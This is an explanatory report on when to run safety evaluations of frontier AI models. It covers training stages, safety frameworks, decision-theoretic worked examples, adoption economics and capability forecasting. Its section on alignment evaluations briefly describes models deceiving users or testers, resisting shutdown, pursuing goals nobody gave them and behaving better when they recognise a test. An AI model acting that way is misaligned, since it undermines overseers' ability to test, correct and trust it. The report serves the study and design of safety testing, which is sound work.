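# When to run safety evaluations in AI development: timing tests around training, scaling and release

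## What is being scheduled, and which decisions depend on it?

A safety evaluation tests what dangerous things an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. The tester, who may work for the company that built the model or for an outside body, gives the model tasks and watches what it does. This report covers evaluations of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the companies that build them.

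An AI company decides separately whether to start training a model, continue training it, let its own staff use it, release it, and build a larger one. A test result can inform a decision only if it arrives beforehand, so the timing of a test matters as well as its quality.

### The life of a model

Before training a model, the developer settles how large it will be and what data it will learn from, then decides whether to start. Starting commits an enormous number of chips and, usually, a product plan. The data, staff and computing power needed to develop a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Companies do sometimes postpone training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced that the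 company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment (roughly, how well its behaviour matches what its developer intends) and the security of its weights. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

Pretraining comes first and is usually the longest stage. The model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, for weeks or months. The result is a "base model", which has learned a great deal but does not yet behave like an assistant. During the run, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. If it saves one every Friday of a twelve-week run, a tester can load the checkpoint from week six and examine it on other machines while training continues. At this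 stage, the developer decides whether to continue, pause or change course.

In post-training, the developer then makes the base model useful by training it further on chosen examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so they decide whether to stop many times rather than once. Recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power when they are used, rather than from size alone. Developers can therefore learn less about the final model from a test at the end of pretraining than they could a few years ago.

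The next decision is whether to let employees use the model on the company's own code and experiments, which often happens well before public release. Internal use can give the model access to valuable systems and even a role in building its successor. In the same essay, Amodei treated internal use as a separate step, saying that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable.

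For release, the developer combines the model with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests and tools that let it search the web. A company can restrict or withdraw a model it offers through its own website, but it cannot take back weights it has published for download. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) sets out a sequence of development and release steps, from continued training through small-scale internal use, large-scale public access and the addition of tools, up to irreversible release. It advises taking the small and reversible steps first.

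After release, the developer may train the model further or connect it to new tools. Each update is a separate decision because it can add abilities that nobody has tested. The developer is also planning its next model and must make scaling decisions, which are decisions about whether to commit more computing power, data or training to a model or its successor. What testers have learned about the current model is some of the best evidence for these decisions. In practice the stages overlap, and a developer may be testing one model for release while training another.

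To judge whether an old test still applies, a developer needs a measure of how much the model has changed since. Computing power alone is a poor measure, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Developers therefore speak of effective compute, which counts both computing power and algorithmic efficiency. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a company that uses three times as much computing power as before and makes its algorithms three times as efficient increases its effective compute ninefold.

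### Three kinds of evaluation

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between testing what a model is able to do and testing what it is inclined to do. Developers also need to test whether their protections work. These three kinds of test become possible at different times.

A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether a model can, for example, find and exploit a software flaw or help a novice through the laboratory steps for making a pathogen. A developer can run one on a checkpoint in the middle of pretraining, but the results may mean little. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a survey of practice among the large developers, warns that an early-stage model's benchmark score might not be informative before fine-tuning. A base model may have learned the relevant biology and still be unable to follow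 an instruction to explain it.

Measuring a model's capabilities requires elicitation, the work of making the model show the most it can do. A low score shows only what testers managed to elicit, and a better method may elicit more. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Many months after it appeared, researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly increase its performance, with no change to its weights. Anyone who had tested it earlier without this technique would have underestimated it. In its published history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations up to October 2024 lacked basic techniques, including step-by-step prompting and taking the best of several attempts. The company judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

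An alignment evaluation, or behavioural evaluation, tests what a model is inclined to do. The tester looks for signs that the model deceives its users, resists being switched off, or pursues goals that nobody gave it. Post-training does much to shape these tendencies, so a test on a base model examines tendencies that the developer is about to change. Researchers can start testing intermediate versions during post-training, but only the finished model behaves as it will for users. Even then, the results are hard to interpret. A model may say that it does not object to being shut down, but Shevlane and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it. A model that can recognise a test might also behave better during the test than it would otherwise.

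The remaining kind of evaluation tests safeguards. Testers act as attackers and try to get harmful help despite the model's refusals, the filters around it and the monitoring of its users. They cannot do this until those protections exist. Developers train the model to refuse during post-training and add filters when they assemble the product, so a test of all the safeguards together happens close to release.

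Testing later in development can be less informative about a model's capabilities. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may appear to lack capabilities it still has, and someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. Partly for this reason, Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing throughout development, since results from the end of the process may reveal little about the base model. OpenAI addresses the problem by running its capability tests on a version that hardly ever refuses.

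A capability score leads to a decision only if someone has set a capability threshold in advance, meaning the level that matters. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Thresholds can also determine which decision a test result affects. OpenAI's policy, excerpted by the evaluation organisation METR in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), has two levels. At "High", OpenAI must have adequate safeguards against misuse before it deploys the model. At "Critical", it must have safeguards while it is still developing the model, whether or not it plans to deploy it. A company that tested only just before release could comply with the first rule but would discover any breach of the second too late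 to prevent it.

### The schedule of 2023

The same paper by Shevlane and colleagues gave the first full timetable for such tests. Its 21 authors included academics and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In this timetable, the developer begins before training the new model, by studying weaker models to forecast what the new run will produce. These include models from previous training runs and small experimental ones built in preparation for the new run. The developer pays particular attention to anything that gets worse as models get larger. The developer then uses the forecast in a risk assessment, which can lead to a delay in starting the run.

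Researchers repeat the tests at regular intervals during the training run. If the results are concerning enough, the developer pauses and finds out why the problem arose. It can then change the data, the training tasks or the model's design, or settle for a smaller model than planned. The paper cautions that these changes should fix the underlying fault and not merely improve the score.

After training, the developer tests the model again before release, with outside researchers and auditors. The results inform whether to release the model and what restrictions to place on it. The developer then widens access in steps as evidence of safety accumulates. Testing continues because users find applications that nobody foresaw and developers update their models.

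A few months later, the UK government published much the same sequence ahead of its AI Safety Summit and stated more explicitly which decision each round of tests could inform. The table below combines both sequences.

| When | What the developer tests | What the result can change |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Earlier or similar models, to see how dangerous abilities grow with size | Whether to start the run, and at what scale |
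| During pretraining and post-training | Checkpoints chosen in advance | Whether to pause or adjust the training |
| After training, before release | The finished model, extensively and with outside testers | Whether to release it, and how |
| After release | The current version, at regular intervals and after major updates | Safeguards, security, access, or withdrawal |

Shevlane and colleagues said that managers who must be ready to stop a run should have other useful work waiting for the chips, and should avoid firm promises to customers or investors about a launch date. They also conceded that the study of smaller models in the first row can miss abilities that emerge only at larger scale.

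The table has no separate row for internal use. The 2023 paper covers it in one sentence, which says that models that help a developer's own researchers and engineers could also need testing before the developer uses them. That was reasonable when such models were mostly coding assistants, but it looks too brief now that developers give models large amounts of research to do. Company policies have begun to fill the gap. Anthropic's current policy requires the company to report on the risks of any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

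### From proposal to company policy

Companies took up the idea through frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies in which a developer names its capability thresholds, describes how it will test for them, and sets out which safeguards or pauses follow if a model reaches one. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first example that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. By December 2025, twelve had published theirs, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of these twelve frameworks, nine covered when or how often to test, nine included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development.

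These documents are voluntary, and the companies that wrote them can change them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and states that it cannot commit to the latter alone. It argues that a careful company which stops while others carry on may leave the world less safe. It has also moved its main risk assessments to a cycle of three to six months, with a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The link from a test result to a halt is now looser than it was in 2023. The frameworks have also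 gained legal weight, as GovAI counts them among the foundations of AI legislation in California, New York and the European Union.

Under all of these schedules, developers get better evidence about a model as their options narrow. Before a training run begins, a developer can still change almost everything about the model, including whether to build it, and there are no dangerous weights to steal. But the developer has no model to test, only forecasts from weaker ones. Just before release, testers can examine the finished model with its safeguards. By then, the company has paid for the run, its staff may have used the model for weeks, and the remaining choices mostly concern who gets access and under what protections.

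For some dangers, a late test is good enough. Misuse by people with few resources generally requires a widely available model, so the Frontier Model Forum considers that developers can address it closer to release. Other dangers can arise while the model is still inside the company: it could act autonomously in unexpected ways, deceive its testers, or offer something a hostile state would steal. These call for the earliest tests, but early results on deception are especially hard to trust because post-training has yet to shape the model's behaviour.

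## What is it worth to know sooner?

Economists and decision theorists weigh an early, rough answer against a late, reliable one using the value of information, which is how much a piece of information saves by changing what someone does. If a company would release its model whether the result was good or bad, the test has no value, however accurate it is.

The calculation rests on expected loss. The expected loss of a choice is the sum of the losses it might lead to, each multiplied by its probability. Without a test, a developer does best to make the choice with the lowest expected loss; call that loss L₀. With a test, the developer sees a result, r, before choosing, and can make the choice that is best in light of r; call the expected loss of that choice L(r). If P(r) is the probability of getting the result r, the value of the test is

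V = L₀ − Σ P(r) × L(r)

where Σ stands for the sum over all possible results. The cost of running the test then comes off V. Before that subtraction V is never negative, because a developer who understands the result can always ignore it. A developer who puts too much faith in a weak test can still do worse than with no test at all, for instance by releasing a dangerous model that it would otherwise have held back.

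People designing a test should therefore start from the decision it will inform. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends identifying the decision first, then the threat, then the abilities a model would need to carry it out, and finally the score that counts as dangerous. Its running example is a decision-maker choosing whether to allow deployment of a system that might help ordinary programmers attack critical infrastructure. Good design does not guarantee that anyone will act on the result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that managers may misunderstand a finding or let other priorities override it. Even a perfect test has no value if they were always going to override its findings.

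### Collingridge's dilemma

The conflict between early and late testing is an instance of Collingridge's dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology. While a technology is young, people can still steer it but know little about its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology is hard to change. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), all at Google DeepMind, applied the dilemma to AI testing in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, where they wrote that early evaluation is less accurate but can shape development more deeply.

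They gave two reasons for starting early anyway. First, developers can learn something from the training data, or from a small model that has had no post-training, and this can help them decide whether to use a dataset or continue a run. Second, a rule from safety engineering holds that the cost of fixing a hazard tends to grow exponentially over a system's life. They offered no measurements of this for AI and conceded that software may partly escape the dilemma, because developers can update it after release at some cost. They advised testing at several points, including after release, and in time to influence decisions. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much accuracy a developer should give up to get an answer sooner.

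### A worked example

Suppose a new model has a 0.1 chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and the developer goes ahead, the total harm is 40, in arbitrary units. Of this, 10 occurs before a late test can run, for instance while staff are using the model inside the company. If a test gives a bad result, the developer can hold the model back, which prevents all later harm.

An early test catches 60% of dangerous models but also flags 20% of safe ones. Holding a model back at that point costs 5. A late test catches 90% of dangerous models and flags only 5% of safe ones, but holding a model back then costs 12, because by then the company has customers waiting and plans that depend on the model.

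The arithmetic is easiest to follow with 1,000 such models, of which 100 are dangerous.

With no test, the developer should go ahead with all the models. The total harm is then 100 × 40 = 4,000, or 4.0 per model, which is less than the loss of 5 per model from holding them all at the early stage.

With the early test alone, the developer holds 60 dangerous models and 180 safe ones. These 240 holds lead to a loss of 240 × 5 = 1,200. The 40 dangerous models that the test misses cause 40 × 40 = 1,600 of harm. The total loss is 2,800, or 2.8 per model.

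With the late test alone, the 100 dangerous models each cause their first 10 units of harm, or 1,000 together. The test then flags 90 dangerous models and 45 safe ones, and holding these 135 adds 135 × 12 = 1,620. The 10 dangerous models it misses add another 10 × 30 = 300. The total is 2,920, or 2.92 per model.

With both tests, the early holds again add 1,200 units to the total loss, and 40 dangerous and 720 safe models continue. Those 40 cause 400 units of harm before the late test. The late test flags 36 of them and 36 safe models, and these 72 holds add 864 units. The 4 dangerous models that pass both tests cause another 120 units of harm. The total loss is 2,584 units, or about 2.58 per model.

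| Expected loss per model | No test | Early test | Late test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm before the late test | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Harm after it | 3.00 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Cost of holding | 0 | 1.20 | 1.62 | 2.06 |
| Total | 4.00 | 2.80 | 2.92 | 2.58 |

The early test is therefore worth 1.2 and the late test 1.08, even though the early test misses four times as many dangerous models and raises four times as many false alarms. Now suppose that all 40 units of harm fall after the late test. The early test's loss stays at 2.8 per model. The late test's loss becomes 1,620 for the holds plus 10 × 40 = 400 for the models it misses. That is 2,020 in all, or 2.02 per model, which makes the late test clearly better.

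The timing of the harm causes this reversal. Each unit of harm that moves from after the late test to before it adds 0.09 to the late test's loss, because the model has a 0.1 chance of being dangerous and the test would have prevented that unit in 90% of those cases. The two tests have equal losses when about 8.7 of the 40 units fall before the late test. The loss from a late hold also matters. With 10 units falling early, the late test would beat the early one if a late hold lost less than about 11 instead of 12. Shevlane and colleagues' advice to have other work ready for the chips and to avoid firm launch promises would reduce that loss.

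Three quarters of the models that the early test flags are safe. The developer should still hold a flagged model, because going ahead carries a one-in-four chance of losing 40, an expected loss of 10, while holding loses only 5. If an early hold lost more than 10, the developer should go ahead even with a flagged model, and the early test would be worth nothing.

Running the late test as well as the early one saves a further 0.22 or so, which may not justify the late test if it is expensive. The calculation also assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, so that the late test catches 90% of the dangerous models that the early one missed. That is probably too optimistic, because if testers failed to bring out a model's abilities in the early test, similar methods may well fail in the late one. The late test would then add less than the table shows.

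### Keeping the choice open

Unlike the developer in the example, who can always stop, a company can't take back its model's weights after publishing them, so waiting to publish has the added value of keeping the choice open.

A developer with only the late test must decide at the outset whether to publish the weights or keep the model on its own servers. If it publishes, it can do nothing about a bad result, and its expected loss is 4.0. If it keeps the model on its servers, its expected loss is 2.92. Keeping control therefore lowers the expected loss by 1.08, so publishing at once makes sense only if it brings at least that much extra benefit over publishing after the test.

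Economists worked out this idea for environmental decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody can undo the development and the area's future value is uncertain. They found that the prospect of learning more about that value strengthens the case for postponing, even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk, because someone who preserves the land can still develop it later. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, so an AI developer that postpones a release but runs no tests in the meantime may gain none of it.

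*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that option value is distinct from the value of information, although the value of information sets a bound on it. Hanemann also found that some of his conclusions need changing when the choice is a matter of degree. This matters for AI because a developer can release a model to a hundred users before releasing it to a million.

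Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for business investment in a 1994 book. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how their option value relates to the older one. In Dixit and Pindyck's account, a firm that builds a factory gives up the chance to wait and see whether demand holds up, so profits must more than cover the factory's cost to justify building it now. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies buying AI. Faster expected progress can make AI more attractive to a company overall while also making a small trial today wiser than installing the current system everywhere.

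These calculations should leave out money already spent. Suppose the developer in the example has spent 50 on training. That 50 is gone whether it holds or releases the model, so it cannot affect which choice is better. But people often count such sunk costs because stopping feels like wasting them. After a bad result from the late test, the chance that the model is dangerous is two in three, and releasing it has an expected further loss of 20. Holding it costs 12, so the developer should hold. If its managers add 10 of the training bill to the cost of holding, that cost will appear to be 22, and they will release the model.

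The mistake is easy to make because some consequences of past spending do matter. A finished model can earn revenue that an unfinished one cannot, and holding it back gives up that revenue. Before training starts, none of the training budget has been spent, so a developer who sees a worrying forecast can still save all of it by cancelling the run.

### Does time teach, or does use?

Economists have also asked how fast society should adopt AI while still learning about its harms. They disagree mainly about where that learning comes from.

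*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is greater if the technology is more capable. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it a little less likely that one will ever come.

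Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage and speeding up only once people are fairly sure it is safe. The paper's example assumes a 20% initial chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. It also assumes that half of the sectors that have switched cannot go back, and that the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years, partly because years without a disaster are only weak evidence of safety. By the paper's updating rule, 20 such years lower the chance of a disaster from 20% to only about 8%.

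If the potential damage is large, society should adopt the new technology more slowly when it improves faster. Raising its growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% a year lengthens the time to full adoption to almost 60 years. Faster growth makes a disaster worse, and it also makes the loss from a short delay smaller relative to the large gains that come later. Where the damage is smaller than the benefit, faster improvement favours faster adoption.

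Companies in this model move too fast because they bear only part of the harm they cause. The same happens in the worked example. A developer that bore half the harm or less would gain nothing from either test run on its own, because even after a bad result it would do no worse by going ahead than by holding. The early test would still be worth 1.2 to everyone together. This gives regulators a reason to tie consequences to test results as well as require testing. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes on use, or a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster has fallen far enough.

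Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that people learn at the same speed whether or not anybody uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and objects to the assumption. In his own model, people discover harm only through use, and wider use of AI makes discovery more likely.

That can reverse the advice. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 35% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 per period. Using it in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4, so someone looking only at that period would refuse. But full use in Gans's model reveals whether the technology is harmful, and if it is, everyone stops. If it is not, which has a 65% chance, they gain 1 in the second period. Counting that period at 90% of the first,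 this adds 0.65 × 0.9 = 0.585 to the expected value. The total is +0.185, so adopting AI is worthwhile partly because it reveals whether AI is harmful.

This argument holds only if adoption can be reversed. If it can't be, an initially optimistic planner should slow down, because mistakes will last. An initially pessimistic planner may still want to try AI on a small scale, since good news could justify wider adoption. The table shows how learning changes the best speed of adoption in Gans's analysis, compared with no learning.

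| | People can stop using AI | People cannot stop using AI |
|---|---|---|
| They learn by using it | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| They learn in the lab | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

The disagreement is older than AI. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed that information arrives over time whether or not the land is developed. The case for waiting is weaker if building on part of the land is the only way to learn what the rest is worth.

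For frontier models, each side is right about different dangers. Before release, testers can study whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and it would be reckless to find out through use. Gans accepts that lab learning works where the lab resembles the world, as in drug trials, but doubts that it works where the harm depends on how people adapt. His example is education, where AI may at first make assessment harder and discourage students, but later give them new and more personal ways to learn. A test before release would capture only the first effect. So a developer can defend releasing a model to learn about its effects on students, but the same argument does little to excuse not testing whether the model can help with weapons.

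### Newer models

Several economists have since tried to combine the two kinds of learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models people learning both as a technology grows and as time passes. A company chooses how far to develop or deploy the technology, cannot reverse what it has done, and cares less about the harms or more about the gains than society does. The regulator does not know how much the company knows. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, which the regulator moves as evidence comes in. The company pays nothing below the cap. If it chooses to go slower than the cap allows, it does so because it values keeping its options open, which also benefits society.

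A cap of this kind resembles the companies' own frameworks, in which test results determine how far a company may take a model. But the theorem does not determine where the cap should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that to democratic deliberation. They also write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. The point about learning by doing is fair, but a good outcome is weak evidence that the risk was small at the time.

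*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a single developer that can first release its system to a limited group. A larger group improves the chance of learning how harmful the system is, but increases the harm if it is harmful. The developer is more optimistic than society, and the regulator cannot see exactly what the developer believes. Taxes therefore fail, even taxes on actual harm, because a developer that expects no harm also expects to pay no tax. Under the best policy, the regulator first either allows full release or requires a limited trial. After a trial, it decides whether the developer may release the system widely or must withdraw it. The paper cites Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026 as a real case, in which the company restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks first.

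Delay can also be worthwhile even if nobody learns anything new about the model, because people can use the time to protect themselves. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes a bank and an attacker who both search for flaws in the bank's software. If the bank gets the AI model first, it can repair some of the flaws before the attacker starts. The best policy may be to withhold the model, stage its release or release it at once, depending on how much wider access is worth.

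The value of extra time, however, depends on what people do with it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates how much time safety research would need. A regulator in his model promises both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year. In his scenario, safety research must cut the danger of the final model by a factor of about 57 to meet the ceiling. Even if the developer devotes all its computing power to that research, this takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises. The inputs are the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

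The worked example has the same weakness because it assumes that a hold prevents all later harm. If the developer did not know how to fix the model, and a hold prevented only half of that harm, neither test would be worth anything on its own.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comes closest to arguing for speed. He considers only the interests of people alive today, a starting point that readers who give weight to future generations will not accept. He compares launching a superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive will die in time if nothing changes, and during any delay people die whom the technology might have saved, so he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But for many settings of his model, the best plan is to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause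 briefly before full deployment, which leaves room for a serious round of testing between the end of training and wide release.

### What the models leave out

None of this work gives a developer a testing schedule. Acemoglu and Lensman treat AI as a single technology that is either harmful or not, so what people learn about it stays true. But a developer learns about one model and then trains a stronger one, and some of the old evidence no longer applies. Their timescales of 40 or 60 years also have little bearing on a company that must decide within weeks.

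The basic models by Acemoglu and Lensman and by Gans don't include false alarms either, so bad news always means real harm. The only possible error is to treat the absence of bad news as proof of safety. Early tests of AI models err in both directions, and in the worked example three quarters of the early holds were mistakes. After several mistaken holds, a developer may start to discount the next warning, an effect that expected-loss calculations for a single model leave out.

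Most of these models also leave out rivals. Gan represents the rival only as a fixed deadline. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) surveys theories in which the prize for arriving first weakens the incentive to be careful, but these form a largely separate literature. A company that expects a competitor to release a similar AI model next month gains less from waiting, because its own delay prevents less of the harm.

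Acemoglu and Lensman, Guerreiro and colleagues, and Gans, in his work on adoption, all leave harm before release out of their models. In these models, a technology does no damage until someone adopts it, so society can safely wait for better evidence. That assumption does not fit an AI model that its developer already uses internally or that a thief could copy. Their models therefore have no counterpart to the 10 units of early harm that put the rough early test ahead of the accurate late one.

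## Can dangers be forecast before a training run begins?

Any warning before a training run has to come from other models: the developer's earlier ones, small ones it trains as experiments, and those competitors have released. Researchers can predict a new model's average performance quite closely, but they are much worse at predicting when it will acquire a particular dangerous skill, which safety decisions usually depend on.

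### From training loss to skills

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its "loss" measures how wrong those predictions are on average, so a lower loss is better. Loss falls so regularly as models grow that researchers describe the pattern with equations called scaling laws. A widely used one dates from 2022, and Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, write it as

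L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β by training many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text and finding the values that best fit the results. They can then use the N and D of a planned run to predict its loss before it starts. If α is 0.3, for instance, making the model ten times larger roughly halves the term A / N^α, and another tenfold increase roughly halves it again.

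Loss is a poor guide to danger, however. In a memo summarising a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that general performance improves predictably with computing power, data and model size, but that nobody can predict individual capabilities. Similarly, in a 2024 study summarised by Pimpale and colleagues, David Owen could use computing power to predict the average score on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, but not the scores on single tasks.

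Forecasting a model's loss may not reveal which dangerous abilities it will have, partly because loss is an average over every kind of text. Very little of that text concerns breaking into computers, so a model could become much better at it while its loss hardly changed. Many dangerous tasks also require a long series of correct steps. If an attack takes 20 steps and the model succeeds at each one 80% of the time, it completes about 1% of attacks. At 90% per step it completes 12%, at 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. The skill at each step improves gradually, but a tester who counts only completed attacks sees almost no success for a long time and then a steep rise.

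Researchers call such a jump an emergent capability. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the choice of score, because a jump on one measure can be a smooth rise on another. Forecasters can therefore predict the success rate per step and use it to calculate the rate for the whole task. But small errors compound over many steps. If a forecaster expects 90% per step and the true figure turns out to be 95%, they will underestimate the number of completed 20-step attacks by a factor of about three.

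### Trends across public models

Training a series of small models is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it for a company's own designs. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used about 100 public models. They found that a few underlying abilities account for most of the differences in benchmark scores, and that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn computing power into those abilities. This method let them predict several supposedly emergent abilities from smaller models. They could also use models' scores on simpler tests to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would act as agents, carrying out tasks with tools.

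Pimpale and colleagues built on this work a year later and checked how well such forecasts perform on models the forecaster has not seen. They first fit a straight line through the best models of each period to predict a general measure of ability from either computing power or release date. They then fit an S-shaped curve to predict the score on a particular benchmark from that measure. As the general measure, they tried both a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks and the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They also tried forecasting without a general measure.

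To test the six resulting methods, they sorted 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and used it to predict the next, then fitted it to the oldest two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for the leading models, on a scale where a perfect benchmark score is 1.

| General measure of ability | Predicting from computing power | Predicting from release date |
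|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Summary of benchmark results | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method was off by about 8 percentage points and the worst by about 20. Those errors are respectable, but some of the test periods were as short as two months, and a developer planning a run needs to look further ahead. The paper's longer forecasts have very wide margins. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, Pimpale and colleagues expected well-equipped agents to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, the interval for matching human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

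Elicitation adds a further error that the backtest does not capture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, solved about 33% of the problems on a software benchmark with the simple tools that Pimpale and colleagues gave it, and 62% with the best public set of tools. This gap is several times larger than the error of the best forecasting method, so a forecaster must predict the tools people will build around a model as well as the model itself. Nearly all the data came from models that improved mainly through pretraining, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that newer models, which reason at length before they answer, could progress faster than forecast.

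Although release date predicts well, it is of limited use to a developer deciding whether to train. A forecast based on release date is the same whether the developer plans an enormous run or a modest one, so it can indicate what the industry will probably be able to do by next summer but not how much danger a particular run would add. Estimating that added danger requires a forecast based on computing power, and the best of those did somewhat worse in the backtest. A company may get better forecasts from private records of its own models, since it knows exactly how much computing power each one used and how its methods have changed.

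### Fine-tuning a weaker model

Trend lines are of little use while every existing model scores zero. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task, can give an earlier signal. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found that models fine-tuned on a task begin to succeed at it at a smaller scale than models that are only given instructions.

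The forecaster takes several models that are too weak to do the task when prompted and fine-tunes copies of each on different amounts of task data. With more data, weaker models begin to succeed. The forecaster fits an equation, which the paper calls an emergence law, to describe how the scale at which success begins shifts as the data increases. Extrapolating the equation to almost no fine-tuning data gives the scale at which a model should succeed from a prompt alone. The tests included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In some cases the method predicted this scale using only models trained with a quarter of the computing power needed to reach it.

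The method can forecast a skill across only a fourfold increase in computing power. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of large training runs, the computing power used in training had grown more than fourfold a year since 2017. At that pace the method gives at most about a year's notice, and none if the developer's next run is ten times larger than its last. The forecaster must also think of the skill in advance and collect examples of it. This is easy for school mathematics, but for weapons it means deliberately teaching a small model to do something dangerous.

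### The length of tasks that models complete

Since 2025, many forecasters have measured AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, applied this measure to self-contained hacking tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and had experts estimate how long the rest would take. It then ran each model on the tasks and calculated the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Finally, it fitted an exponential curve to the results for the best models of each period to estimate how quickly this length doubles.

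In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Starting from 16-minute tasks, the slower rate gives about 45 minutes after a year and the faster rate about 94, so three months of new evidence roughly doubled the forecast. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

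AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This was a sound check of how well the curve fitted past results, but it could not show whether the next model would stay on the curve, and AISI stressed that the curve is not a prediction.

The measurements are also becoming harder to make. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI can still calculate a length for such models only because it limits how much text they can process per task, which understates their abilities. AISI later found that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve.

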